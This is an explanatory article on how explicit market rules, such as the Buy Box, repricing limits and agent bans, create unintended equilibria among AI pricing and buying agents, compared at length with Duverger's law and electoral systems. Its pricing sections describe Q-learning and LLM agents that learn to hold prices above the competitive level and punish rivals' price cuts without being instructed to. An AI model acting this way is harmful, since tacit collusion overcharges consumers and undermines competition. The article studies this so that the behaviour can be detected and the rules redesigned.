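# Unintended equilibria from explicit rules in markets of AI agents

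## Background: rules, equilibria, collusion and consolidation

Software sets many of the prices in online shops, and during 2026 it has begun to do some of the buying. These software agents meet under explicit rules: an auction format, a formula that ranks offers, a limit on how often a price may change, or a protocol (a shared technical standard for how agents find, identify, message or pay one another). An unintended equilibrium is a stable outcome of such a rule that its designers did not intend. The best-known example is Duverger's law in political science, the tendency of winner-takes-all voting to leave a country with two viable parties. In markets of AI agents, the main worries are collusion, in which sellers keep prices high instead of competing, and consolidation, in which sales or services gather in fewer firms.

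Suppose two sellers compete in a marketplace that shows shoppers only the cheapest offer for each product. Many platforms have some version of this rule, often called the "Buy Box", as Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues note in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026). A marketplace might adopt it to make sellers compete on price. The rule gives all the prominence (the share of customers who see a seller's offer) to one seller, so each seller has to respond to the other's price cuts. Both install software that matches any cut at once. A cut then no longer wins customers for long, and both sellers can leave their prices high. The marketplace did not intend this outcome, but neither seller gains by changing its behavior alone.

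An unintended equilibrium forms when a rule creates an incentive, agents adapt to it, and the outcome becomes stable. The same steps can describe an auction or a payment standard. An explanation that blames a rule can be wrong about any of these steps. Sellers may overlook the incentive, their software may be too crude to adapt to it, or prices may never settle.

### Equilibrium and repeated play

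A Nash equilibrium, here called an equilibrium, is a pattern of behaviour in which no participant can gain by changing only its own behaviour. Suppose two sellers, A and B, each choose a high or a low price. The table gives A's profit first and B's second.

| | B prices high | B prices low |
|---|---|---|
| A prices high | 10, 10 | 2, 16 |
| A prices low | 16, 2 | 6, 6 |

If seller B prices high, seller A earns 10 by also pricing high and 16 by undercutting. If B prices low, A earns 2 at the high price and 6 at the low one. The low price is better for A either way, and B faces the same choice. So if they compete only once, both price low and earn 6 each. Both would prefer to price high and earn 10 each, but that is not an equilibrium, because either seller could gain 6 by undercutting the other.

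In a repeated game the same players meet period after period and can react to what happened before. How much this matters depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much an agent values the next period's profit against this period's. With δ = 0.9, a profit of 10 next period counts as 9 today. Now suppose each seller prices high until the other undercuts, and from then on prices low for ever. Staying at the high price is worth

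10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ).

Undercutting brings 16 once and 6 in every period after that:

16 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 16 + 6δ/(1 − δ).

Staying is at least as good as undercutting when 10/(1 − δ) ≥ 16 + 6δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 10 ≥ 16 − 10δ, or δ ≥ 0.6. At δ = 0.8, staying is worth 50 and undercutting 40, so a seller keeps its price. At δ = 0.5, staying is worth 20 and undercutting 22, so it undercuts. The threat of punishment is believable because low prices on both sides are an equilibrium, so neither seller would want to abandon the punishment alone.

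The threshold of 0.6 is the gain from undercutting divided by the gap between the undercutter's profit and the profit under punishment, or (16 − 10)/(16 − 6). Rules can change these profits. For example, if a ranking formula sends so many extra customers to the cheaper seller that undercutting earns 21 instead of 16, the threshold rises to 11/15, or about 0.73, and high prices become harder to sustain. Rules can also change δ by setting how often sellers can reprice. Sellers with a weekly discount factor of 0.5 cannot sustain high prices if they can reprice only once a week. If they can reprice twice a week, they can sustain high prices because the discount factor per period becomes the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71, which is above the original threshold of 0.6.

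The general version of this result is the folk theorem. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) build their model of pricing agents on it in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, where sellers can sustain collusion without an agreement only if they are patient enough. Patient sellers may still charge low prices, because low prices in every period are an equilibrium at any discount factor. Most repeated games have many equilibria, and Hillenbrand and colleagues counted them in a small Buy Box market. Two sellers with no costs take turns choosing a whole-number price from 2 to 10, and the cheaper one makes the sale. The researchers listed all 67,068 distinct pricing formulas that a seller could build from a simple menu, and computed the expected profit for every pairing over 50 periods. Every price from 2 to 10 was a possible equilibrium. When a rule sends every sale to the cheapest seller, the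 price that emerges therefore depends on the agents as well as on the rule.

### High prices and collusion

A supracompetitive price is any price above the one-shot competitive equilibrium, whatever its cause. To compare such prices across markets, researchers use a price index on which 0 is the competitive equilibrium price and 1 is the monopoly price, the one that a single owner of all the firms would choose:

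index = (price − competitive price)/(monopoly price − competitive price).

If the competitive price is 20 and the monopoly price is 30, a price of 27 has an index of 0.7. The index can also fall outside the range 0 to 1. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) had a small untrained language model set prices and measured an index of about 13. The model's price was supracompetitive, but it was also a mistake, since the model earned roughly an eighth of the competitive profit.

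Collusion is a narrower idea. In explicit collusion, rivals agree on prices. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's post *AI and collusion* (2026) describes two online poster sellers who agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon, then used pricing software to carry out the agreement. In tacit collusion, rivals keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement, because undercutting would bring punishment. The distinction matters in law. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains that regulators have traditionally looked for explicit collusion, but a pair of learning algorithms leaves no secret agreement to find.

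Tacit collusion requires enforcement as well as a high price, meaning that a rival responds to a price cut in a way that makes the cut unprofitable. Prices alone do not reveal enforcement, because it concerns what a seller would do after a cut that may never happen. Tran and Yu give an example in which two firms both charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63. A rival that drops to 1.63 in the next period has matched the cut in full, while one that stays at 1.81 is not enforcing the high price. Partial responses are harder to interpret, because in their pricing game a firm that cares only about current profit already matches 29 to 44 per cent of a rival's cut, as a lower price has become its best reply. A response counts as evidence of enforcement only if it goes beyond that and the cut loses money.

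*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses a looser term, "autonomous algorithmic collusion", for supracompetitive outcomes that algorithms produce without any human design to collude. High prices can meet that definition even if nobody enforces them, though they are then not tacit collusion in the strict sense.

### Consolidation

Economists measure market concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares: H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ². If one firm has the whole market, H = 1. If n firms have equal shares, H = n × (1/n)² = 1/n, so 1/H is the number of firms. For unequal shares, N = 1/H is the effective number of firms, meaning the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same H. Political scientists count parties with the same formula, which makes party systems and markets easy to compare.

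Two firms with 75 and 25 per cent of sales have H = 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625 and an effective number of 1.6. The effective number can be much smaller than the actual number of firms. If one firm has 55 per cent of sales, three have 10 per cent each and fifteen have 1 per cent each, the market has nineteen firms, but H is 0.334 and the effective number is 3.0. Consolidation means that H rises and N falls.

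Consolidation can occur without collusion. Two firms that split a market evenly, for example, may still undercut each other every day. With AI agents, the worry about consolidation concerns both sellers and the companies that supply the agents. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, warns that one or a few suppliers could come to decide what people buy and from whom, and could charge merchants high commissions for access. This is a forecast from an opinion piece, not a measurement of market shares.

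### The agents and where they trade

A pricing agent is software that sets a seller's prices, whether by a fixed formula, a learning algorithm or a language model. OECD's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition in G7 Jurisdictions* (2025) lists travel, entertainment, retail and platform-based services among the sectors that have adopted such software. Amazon sellers can get a "repricer" from Amazon or from outside firms such as BQool and Seller Snap. A typical repricer asks the seller for if-then rules for what to do after winning or losing the Buy Box. *Institutional AI* (2026) infers from earlier research that a substantial part of the competition on large platforms is now between bots. Good counts are scarce. Hillenbrand and colleagues still rely on a 2017 European Commission finding that most online firms tracked rivals' prices and that two-thirds of those used pricing software.

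Q-learning is a simple learning algorithm that keeps an estimated value for each action and updates it from experience. In pricing studies it usually keeps a separate set of estimates for each situation, such as last period's prices. After each period it computes

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next situation),

where α, the learning rate, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Early on the algorithm often picks actions at random, and later it mostly picks the one with the highest estimate. In the two-seller game with δ = 0.8, suppose it has come to value continued high prices at 50 and a price war at 30. Undercutting is then worth 16 + 0.8 × 30 = 40, so it keeps its price high. In simulations by Calvano and three co-authors in 2020, Q-learners punished price cuts and then returned to the high price, a pattern that *Who Leads and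 Who Collects* (2026) calls the signature of tacit collusion. Outside simulations, plain if-then rules remain far more common in online retail than learners of this type.

An LLM agent is a large language model that acts in a market through written prompts and replies. Tran and Yu's trading agents receive a plain-language description of the market, an instruction to maximise total profit, the results of the last 30 periods and a note the agent wrote to itself. They reply with an order and a new note. The prompt never mentions competition or punishment. Such agents need no long training in the market, so they are plausible products for real sellers. Keppo and colleagues judged in March 2026, however, that commercial use was too recent to have produced public data at scale. Most of what researchers know about how LLM agents set prices therefore comes from simulated markets.

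A buying agent searches, compares or purchases for a customer. In March 2026, *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a UK government publication, found that most consumer AI still supported decisions and left the action to the user. But Colville counts OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI among the companies that have released personal agents since the middle of the year. On 13 November OpenAI launched a wallet that its "dots" agents can use to pay. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), but the wallet is available at first only to Pro subscribers in the United States. They must approve each purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026). OpenAI expects users eventually to let agents handle purchases entirely, within limits on spending,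 category or time.

Sellers differ on whether to accept AI agents as customers. Goswami reported in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (2026) that Amazon banned Meta's Muse assistant in September while Shopify let it in. United Airlines said in November that it would block agents from booking tickets. Such bans are themselves explicit rules about who can take part in a market.

### When a rule is to blame

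A market with a rule can have a bad outcome that the rule did not cause. Three tests help identify an unintended equilibrium that the rule did cause: the outcome changes when only the rule changes, it persists as agents adapt, and the rule's author did not seek it.

It is easy to change only the rule in a simulation, but harder in the field because firms tend to change several things at once. Tran and Yu copy a running market together with all its future random draws, then force one seller to cut its price in the copy, so any later difference must come from the cut. A researcher can vary a rule in the same way. Isolating the rule matters because other parts of a market can also affect prices. In an experiment with human participants, Hillenbrand and colleagues kept the Buy Box rule fixed and varied the dashboard on which participants built their pricing formulas. Average prices were highest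 when the dashboard offered a ready-made tit-for-tat formula, which copies the rival's last price. Since the rule did not change, the dashboard's design can explain that increase.

A price that has stopped moving may not last. Tran and Yu trained a small language model against a rival that copied its prices. When two copies of the resulting agent competed, they held prices at or above the monopoly level, but neither reacted to a price cut, and cutting was profitable. Those prices would last only until a seller tried a lower one. New kinds of agent can also change a settled pattern. When Hillenbrand and colleagues had language models instead of people build the formulas, models with step-by-step reasoning reached substantially higher prices than the human sellers had, and models without it reached low ones.

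The aim of a rule's author is the hardest thing to establish, because the author may profit from the outcome. As Hillenbrand and colleagues point out, a platform that takes a commission on sales has a reason to favor high prices. Amazon's stated grounds for blocking Muse were security, privacy and transparency, while Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, places the block in a wider fight over control of the customer relationship. If such bans steer purchases to the marketplaces' own assistants, that could be a side effect of a security rule or the reason for having it. Internal documents may settle which. Conduct is weaker evidence, but an author who learns of the outcome and keeps the rule has at least accepted it.

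## How electoral formulas produce party systems

In 1946 the French political scientist Maurice Duverger proposed three laws that link a country's voting system to its number of parties. As Duverger (1972) restated them in *Factors in a Two-Party and Multiparty System*, a majority vote on one ballot favours two parties, proportional representation favours many, and a majority vote on two ballots favours many parties that form coalitions. Proportional representation gives each party a share of seats close to its share of votes. The one-ballot system is now usually called plurality voting or first-past-the-post. Each district has one seat, and the candidate with the most votes wins it, even with less than half the total. "Duverger's law" usually means the claim that this system favours two parties.

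### The mechanical and psychological effects

Duverger explained the law by two effects. The mechanical effect is that plurality voting gives small parties a smaller share of the seats than of the votes. Suppose parties A, B and C win 45, 35 and 20 per cent of the vote in a country with ten districts. A comes first in six districts and B in four, so C wins nothing. The effective number of parties, which weights each party by its size, is

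1/(0.45² + 0.35² + 0.20²) = 1/0.365 = 2.74 by votes, and

1/(0.6² + 0.4²) = 1/0.52 = 1.92 by seats.

The way votes are converted into seats can nearly shut a party out of parliament, even before any voters switch parties. Duverger's example is the British Liberal Party, which won 11.2 per cent of the votes in 1964 but only 1.4 per cent of the seats. The same conversion favours the largest party. Under the cube law, an old British rule of thumb, the ratio of two parties' seats is the cube of the ratio of their votes, so a lead of 52 to 48 in votes becomes about 56 to 44 in seats.

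The psychological effect is that voters and candidates anticipate this and adapt. Duverger imagined a district with 100,000 moderate voters and 80,000 communists. If two moderate parties stand and each gets more than 20,000 votes, neither can reach 80,000 and the communist wins. By the next election, the moderate parties have a strong reason to merge or, if they don't, moderate voters have a strong reason to abandon the weaker one.

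The same thing can happen to party C. If it loses 15 of its 20 percentage points at the next election, 12 to B and 3 to A, the vote shares become 48% for A, 47% for B and 5% for C, and the effective number of parties by votes falls from 2.74 to 2.20. The new pattern is stable because a few supporters who returned to C would not win it a seat and would give up their influence on the close race between A and B.

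Duverger thought that parties grow out of social forces, and that the voting system affects their number by slowing the growth of new parties and speeding the decline of weak ones. Plurality voting nearly eliminated the British Liberals between 1920 and 1935, while Belgium's Liberals survived after the country adopted proportional representation around 1900.

### The M + 1 rule

Duverger's law predicts two competitors in districts with one seat. Gary Cox's *Electoral Rules and Electoral Coordination* (1999) extends the law to districts with M seats, where at most M + 1 candidates are viable, meaning that they have a realistic chance of winning. Where people vote for party lists, the limit applies to lists.

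To see why, take a district with three seats where each voter has one vote. If everyone can roughly predict the finishing order, the top two candidates are safe, and the only real contest is for the last seat, between the candidates expected to come third and fourth. A vote for the fifth candidate achieves nothing, so there are four viable candidates. The rule applies both to candidates, who tend not to stand if they expect to come fifth, and to voters, who tend to desert a fifth candidate who stands anyway.

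The participants have to care mainly about the current election and share good information about each candidate's chances. *Making Votes Count* (Cox 1997) adds two conditions for voters. No candidate can be a sure winner, because supporters of minor candidates would then have no reason to switch, and not too many voters can be indifferent between the other candidates. Even when all these conditions hold, the rule sets only an upper limit, as Cox stresses in the book's chapter *Some concluding comments on strategic voting*. A district where one party takes nearly every vote also satisfies the rule.

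Participants who plan further ahead may refuse to coordinate. Suppose two factions of a left-wing party will lose a district if both stand. Each may stand anyway, accepting defeat now to show it will not back down, because the faction that outlasts the other may hold the nomination for years. Repeated play can therefore increase the number of competitors, at least early on.

Adjustment can be slow, as it was in Japan. From 1947 to 1993 most Japanese districts had three to five seats, and each voter had one vote. The Liberal Democratic Party, formed in 1955, often split its own support at its first election in 1958 by putting up too many candidates. It improved steadily afterwards, and districts moved towards M + 1 serious candidates, where M is the number of seats. Steven Reed concluded in 1991 that politicians had not understood the system and learned from painful experience. Cox argues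 instead that they understood the danger but could not yet tell which candidates were viable. The Japanese already had a word for the mistake, *tomodaore*, "falling down together". The slow decline in surplus candidates fits both accounts, so it is not enough to establish whether politicians were reasoning or learning by trial and error.

### The seat product model

While the M + 1 rule limits the competitors in one district, the seat product model of Rein Taagepera and Matthew Shugart estimates the number of parties in a whole parliament. It uses only the average number of seats per district, M, and the number of seats in the assembly, S:

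effective number by seats = (M × S)^(1/6).

The exponent comes from repeatedly estimating a number as the geometric mean of its lowest and highest possible values. In a district with M seats, between 1 and M parties win seats. Taagepera and Shugart (1993), in *Predicting the Number of Parties*, a forerunner of the model, took the geometric mean of these limits, √(1 × M) = √M. By the same reasoning, a parliament that fills all S seats from one national district should contain √S parties. A country with many districts should fall between √M and √S, so the expected number of parties with at least one seat is their geometric mean, (MS)^(1/4). The effective number is smaller because some of these parties are tiny. In the model, it equals (MS)^(1/4) raised to the power 2/3, or (MS)^(1/6).

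For an assembly with 650 single-member districts, like the British House of Commons, M × S = 650. The model predicts 650^(1/4) = 5.0 parties with seats and an effective number of 650^(1/6) = 2.94. For an assembly that fills 150 seats from one national district, as the Netherlands does, M × S = 150 × 150 = 22,500. The model predicts 12.2 parties with seats and an effective number of 5.31.

The table compares the model with results from three countries that use plurality voting, almost entirely in single-member districts. The British figure comes from *What can the Effective Number of Parties tell us about First Past the Post?* (Worth, 2026), a guest post for a group that campaigns for proportional representation. The averages for Canada and Barbados use the election-by-election figures in Trinity College Dublin's *Election indices*.

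| Country and period | Seats | Predicted effective number by seats | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 650 | 2.94 | 2.24 |
| Canada, average of 25 elections, 1945–2021 | 245 to 338 | 2.50 to 2.64 | 2.53 |
| Barbados, average of 12 elections, 1971–2022 | 24 to 30 | 1.70 to 1.76 | 1.55 |

The model predicts the Canadian average almost exactly, but single elections ranged from 1.54 effective parties in 1958 to 3.22 in 2006. A formula with no political information can predict a long-run average without predicting the next election. Barbados has the same voting system but a much smaller parliament and, as the model implies, fewer effective parties.

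For votes, the model adds one party to the raw number before taking the power 2/3. This predicts (12.2 + 1)^(2/3) = 5.6 parties for the Netherlands, where the actual number was 6.9 at the election before 1977. It predicts 3.3 for Britain, where the actual number was 4.76 in 2024. British voters thus spread their votes over more parties than the model predicts, although their parliament contained fewer than predicted.

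Larger comparisons mostly support the seat product model. Li and Shugart (2016) found that district size, assembly size and the share of seats that a country fills at a higher tier were enough to predict the effective number of parties, measured by either votes or seats. Adding ethnic diversity hardly improved the estimates. According to *A dynamic seat product model* (2026), the original formula is remarkably accurate but works best for simple systems with a single tier of districts. *A Solution to the Seat-Product Problem* (2024) calls such models the best available explanation of why party systems fragment, but finds that their estimates are biased upward because they infer the effective number of parties from the largest party alone.

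A model can fit seat results well even if nobody anticipated the effects of the electoral rules. For example, a one-seat district has one winning party however its voters behave. *Electoral districts as samples from the national population* (Hanretty, 2025) extends this idea by treating the winners in each district as a random sample of the national parliament. The method makes no assumptions about the rationality of voters or politicians, yet its predictions for districts were between 2 and 45 per cent more accurate than those of the leading earlier account, from the seat product model. Evidence for the psychological effect has to come from votes, because voters could have chosen otherwise.

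The broadest evidence on votes comes from *Was Duverger Correct?* (Singer, 2012), which compared 6,745 single-seat contests in 53 democracies. Outside Canada, India and the United Kingdom, the top two parties took at least 90 per cent of the vote in 72 per cent of plurality contests. Under majority rule, where a second ballot is possible, they did so in less than 1 per cent. Under plurality voting, parties in fourth place or lower got little support, but third parties did not disappear. The plurality results are close to Duverger's prediction, though the average district falls somewhat short of pure two-party competition.

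### What happened when countries changed the rules

Researchers who compare countries can mistake a national habit for the effect of a rule. Comparing one country before and after a reform holds the country constant, although other things may change at the same time.

New Zealand used plurality voting until it switched to a mixed-member proportional system in 1996. According to Worth, its effective number of parties by votes had already risen from 1.99 in 1951 to 3.52 in 1993, but the number by seats was only 2.16 in 1993. By 2023 the numbers were 4.10 by votes and 3.81 by seats, so the seat figure had changed far more since 1993 than the vote figure. Plurality voting had kept small parties out of parliament but had failed to stop people from voting for them, and this failure built pressure for reform.

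In Chile, the dictator Augusto Pinochet imposed two-seat districts in which the leading list won both seats only if it had more than double the votes of the runner-up. If the Right had 40 per cent of the vote in a district and faced a united Left, it would win one seat with a single list but none if it split its vote equally between two. When democratic elections resumed in 1989, most districts quickly had two serious lists. The effective number of parties by seats, counting each joint list as one party, stayed between 1.95 and 2.17 from 1989 to 2013. After Chile moved to larger districts, that number rose to 3.14 in 2017 and 4.13 in 2021.

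The Chilean parties, however, ran on shared lists without merging, because the rule penalised division between lists but not between parties. As Cox points out, an electoral system acts on whatever unit competes under it. Counting parties would have missed most of the rule's effect, and counting lists would have exaggerated the decline in political variety.

Stricter electoral rules have had less effect on existing parties elsewhere. France had 6.1 effective parties when it moved from proportional representation to two-round voting in 1958, and it remained a multiparty country. Italy had 6.6 when it adopted a mixed system with a strong majority element in 1993, and the number fell only slightly over the next three elections. These cases are weak tests of Duverger's law because neither country adopted pure plurality voting, but they fit Duverger's own doubt that a one-ballot system would reduce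 an established multiparty system to two parties.

### Where two-party competition fails

A country with regional parties can have many parties nationally even if the law holds in every district. Suppose parties A and B split every northern district evenly, while C and D do the same in the south. Each district has 2 effective parties, but the country has 4. Cox measures this gap as a percentage of the national figure. In India from 1957 to 1977, the average district had 2.6 effective parties by votes and the country had 4.2, so the gap was (4.2 − 2.6)/4.2, or 38 per cent. In Britain from 1955 to 1992, it was 11 per cent.

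Plurality voting gives politicians in one district no direct reason to join forces with politicians in another. They need some other reason, such as a central government powerful enough to be worth controlling. In the United States the average district has had about two effective parties since 1790, yet the national number occasionally exceeded 5 in the nineteenth century. Pradeep Chhibber and Ken Kollman attribute the later decline in the national number to the growth of federal spending. The timing does not fit perfectly, because the gap between the district and national numbers closed for good in the 1920s, before federal spending jumped with the New Deal in the 1930s.

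Canada, India and Britain also depart from Duverger's law within individual districts. Singer found that the top three parties there averaged 49, 30 and 13 per cent of the vote, and all other parties combined averaged 7 per cent. The top two together reached 90 per cent in only 18 per cent of contests. The third party's vote exceeded the winner's margin in 1.4 per cent of districts in the United States, 30 per cent in Canada, 36 per cent in Britain and 43 per cent in India. These figures are upper limits on how often voters failed to coordinate, because some of the third party's supporters may have had no preference between the top two.

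Britain has since moved further from two-party competition. The University of Exeter's *Small changes in turnout could substantially alter election results in the future* reports an average of 3.4 effective parties per constituency in 2024, compared with 2.4 in other years. More than three-quarters of constituencies had at least three effective parties. Labour still won 63.2 per cent of the seats with 33.7 per cent of the vote, so the mechanical effect was very strong even though the psychological effect was weak.

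Coordination sometimes fails because voters lack information. To desert the third party, voters must agree on which party is third. In Papua New Guinea, which also had one-seat districts, expectations were so chaotic in 1987 that the average district had nearly 14 candidates. Singer left the country out of the analysis as an extreme outlier. When uncertainty is milder, voters may coordinate partially. In a model by Myatt (2007), each voter sees only a private, imperfect signal of the candidates' popularity, so some supporters of the trailing candidate switch and others stay. Older models assumed better shared knowledge and predicted that all of them would switch.

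### Did anyone intend the result?

Duverger noted that causation runs both ways, since a two-party system also favours the adoption of one-ballot voting. Colomer made this reverse effect the main argument of *It's Parties That Choose Electoral Systems (or Duverger's Laws Upside Down)*. *The Strategy and History of Electoral System Choice* calls it the "micro-mega rule": large parties prefer small assemblies and few seats per district, which shut out rivals, while small parties prefer large assemblies and many seats per district, which let them in.

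Under plurality voting, a party is certain to win a district only if it has more than half of the votes. A party that expects to stay above that level can safely keep the system. If no party expects to, even the governing party may prefer the secure share of seats it would get under proportional representation to the chance of losing nearly all of them. Belgium's Liberals faced this choice in the 1890s, as the Socialists grew and the country approached four effective parties. They supported the change to proportional representation in 1899.

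Colomer tested the argument on 219 elections in 87 countries. In 37 countries that moved from majority or plurality voting to mixed or proportional systems, the effective number of parties, measured by votes, averaged 3.9 at the last election before the reform and 4.3 at the first one after it, so most of the parties were already there before the rules changed. In a statistical model of 70 elections under majority or plurality rules, the probability of a switch rose above 50 per cent only when the effective number of parties reached about four.

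These results make it harder to credit proportional representation with creating multiparty politics, but they do not show that voting rules have no effect. The 37 countries were ready for reform because they already had many parties, so we cannot infer from their small increase what would happen in a settled two-party country. Colomer also counts parties by their votes, but the largest immediate effect of a reform is on seats. Colomer concludes that party systems and voting rules reinforce each other. Chile provides clearer evidence that the rule had an effect, because the parties that formed joint lists had not chosen the system.

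Duverger's law is good evidence that a rule can shape competition, but weaker evidence that the rule's designers did not want the result. When two large parties know what plurality voting does and keep it, the resulting two-party parliament is not an accident. Designers do misjudge their rules, though. Italy's governing Christian Democrats passed a law in 1953 that favoured any group with half the votes, then fell short of half. In 1993 some on the Italian left expected the new electoral system to simplify politics in their favour, but the parties remained numerous.

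### Conditions for a fair comparison

Whether markets of AI agents behave like party systems depends first on the agents' ability to anticipate outcomes. Voters leave a third party because they expect it to lose the next election. A Q-learning algorithm reacts to past profits and losses, so it may reach the same outcome more slowly or settle on another one. An LLM agent can read a rule in its prompt and might respond before it has lost any money. The Japanese dispute shows that a gradual trend could come from either reasoning or trial and error. A better test is to announce a new rule and see whether agents change their behaviour before they lose money under it.

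Repeated play also matters, but it affects elections and pricing differently. In elections, patient factions may keep contesting a district and delay the move to two competitors. In the pricing game with two sellers, patience makes high prices easier to sustain. A market with patient agents could therefore have many sellers and still have high prices. The number of chances to correct mistakes matters as well. Japanese parties had one general election every few years, while pricing software can make many adjustments in a day.

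Participants also need shared information about who is viable. In a market, sellers might need to see each other's prices, or buyers might need to know which payment standard others will adopt. If each agent sees only part of the market, Myatt's result suggests that agents would coordinate only partially and weaker competitors would keep some business. The survival of a third seller or standard would then not prove that the rule has no effect.

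Finally, the rule has to vary across otherwise similar settings. The United States fits Duverger's law unusually well, but a post on an LSE blog points out that it also has a presidential system and few limits on campaign spending, which may favour two parties under any voting rule. Comparisons between online marketplaces have the same weakness, and platforms, like parties, may choose rules that suit them. Rule changes are most useful when the competitors did not choose them and the effects are measured at the level where the rule acts. A single auction or product listing corresponds to a district, and a whole marketplace to a country.

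Rules in one setting can affect behaviour in another. Singer found that plurality districts had more fragmented votes when other seats in the same country used rules that favoured many parties. Parties that compete for proportional seats have a reason to stand in the plurality districts as well. Similarly, a seller that uses the same pricing software on two marketplaces could carry pricing behaviour from one to the other. A comparison between the two would then understate the effect of their different rules.

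## How pricing agents reach high prices without an agreement

A Q-learning algorithm starts setting prices with no information about its customers or its rival, and no concept of competition. If two such algorithms end up charging high prices, they learned to do so by trial and error. Most later studies have copied or modified the experiment in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020).

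### Two Q-learners and a forced price cut

Two sellers offer similar but not identical products, which cost them 1 per unit. They set prices at the same moment, see both prices, and start again. Customers follow a logit demand formula, under which seller 1 serves the share

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

of all potential customers, and seller 2 likewise. The final 1 stands for people who buy nothing. A seller that raises its price loses customers gradually, because some prefer its product anyway.

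At the competitive price of 1.47, each seller serves 47 per cent of customers and earns 0.223 per potential customer. At the monopoly price of 1.92, each serves 36 per cent but earns 0.338. A seller that cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.66 while its rival keeps its price at 1.92 earns 0.412. If a cut leads to competitive prices for ever, the formula from the background section gives a threshold discount factor of (0.412 − 0.338)/(0.412 − 0.223), or about 0.39. Sellers with a discount factor above this threshold can sustain the monopoly price.

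Each algorithm chooses among 15 prices based only on the two prices set in the last period. This gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations, and the algorithm keeps 225 × 15 = 3,375 estimates, one for each price in each situation. The researchers treated learning as complete when neither algorithm's highest-rated price had changed in any situation for 100,000 periods. In the middle of the range of settings they tested, this took about 850,000 periods on average, or about 19 months for a seller that reprices every minute.

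The researchers measured the result with an index that works like the price index but uses profits. Across all their combinations of learning rate and exploration, the average index was between 0.70 and 0.90. Prices were almost always above the competitive level and rarely as high as the monopoly price. In the setting the researchers examined most closely, about half of the 1,000 sessions ended in an equilibrium, and on average a seller could have raised its profit by only 0.2 per cent by changing its behaviour. Both sellers charged the same constant price in little more than a quarter of sessions, and the rest had unequal prices, cycles or both.

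High prices could still be a mistake if neither algorithm has learned that undercutting the other would raise its profit. To test this, the researchers forced one trained algorithm to cut its price. The other cut its price too, and after a limited period of low prices, both gradually returned to their earlier prices. Tran and Yu repeated the test in 2026 and found that the rival's cut was 1.3 times as large as the forced one, and that the seller that cut first lost money. A rival maximizing only its current profit would have followed less than half of the cut. The larger response is therefore enforcement, which the algorithms learned without being instructed to punish price cuts.

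### Punishment, correlated errors and frozen prices

Punishment works only if sellers remember past prices and give some weight to future profits. When Calvano and colleagues lowered that weight, the discount factor, to 0.35, the profit index fell from above 0.8 to 0.16, close to the 0.12 that their coarse list of prices could produce by itself. But when they lowered it further, the index rose slightly. Punishment has little effect on sellers that give future profits so little weight, so something else was keeping prices up. The researchers suspected that a lower discount factor makes the algorithm overwrite old experience faster and so learn less well. They also pointed to a 2008 simulation by Waltman and Kaymak in which short-sighted learners without memory restricted their output even more than far-sighted learners with memory.

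*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) identifies a mechanism that can produce such results. The algorithms in the paper keep one estimate per price and no record of the rival's past prices, so they cannot punish it for undercutting. In the game from the background section, two sellers earn 10 each at the high price and 6 each at the low price. If only one undercuts, it earns 16 and its rival earns 2. Suppose the sellers care only about current profit.

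1. While both price high, each estimates the high price at about 10. Now and then one of them tries the low price and earns 16, so its estimate for the low price climbs.
2. Once that estimate passes 10, the seller switches to the low price. Its rival, now earning 2, soon switches as well.
3. Both earn 6, and their estimates for the low price sink towards 6. Their estimates for the high price stay well above 6, because they rarely try it any more.
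4. The low price now looks worse than the high one, and both sellers go back up at about the same time.

The stale estimate in the third step is an error, since a seller that raised its price alone would earn 2. Each seller experiments independently, but its profit depends on both prices, so the two sellers make similar errors at similar times. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. It produces cycles in which the sellers price high most of the time. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) summarises their result as applying when both sellers explore at the same moderate rate, and uses simulations to study unequal rates.

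The cycle depends on the algorithm being slow to update its estimates for prices it rarely charges. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that the cycle disappears when the algorithm updates its estimates for all prices at the same speed. It also disappears when the algorithm learns after each period what the other prices would have earned. In both cases, the algorithm learns to avoid any price that earns less than another whatever the rival does, which in this game is the high price.

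Too little exploration can also leave prices high, but in this case they settle at a fixed level instead of cycling. Many firms use software that is simpler than Q-learning. It fits a demand curve to the firm's own past prices and sales, then charges whatever price that curve makes most profitable. The curve often leaves out rivals' prices. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) gives an example with two sellers that have no costs. Each sells 2.5 − p + 0.4r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. The competitive price is 2.5/1.6 = 1.56 and the monopoly price is 2.5/1.2 = 2.08.

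If the two prices have moved independently, the seller correctly estimates from its data that raising its price by 1 reduces its sales by 1 unit. But if the rival's price has tended to rise by half as much as the seller's, the same increase seems to reduce sales by only 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 units. The seller then underestimates how many customers it would lose by raising its price alone, and it charges too much. If the rival's price has moved by k for every 1 that the seller's price moved, both prices settle at 2.5/(1.6 − 0.4k). That is 1.56 for k = 0, 1.79 for k = 0.5, and the full monopoly price for k = 1.

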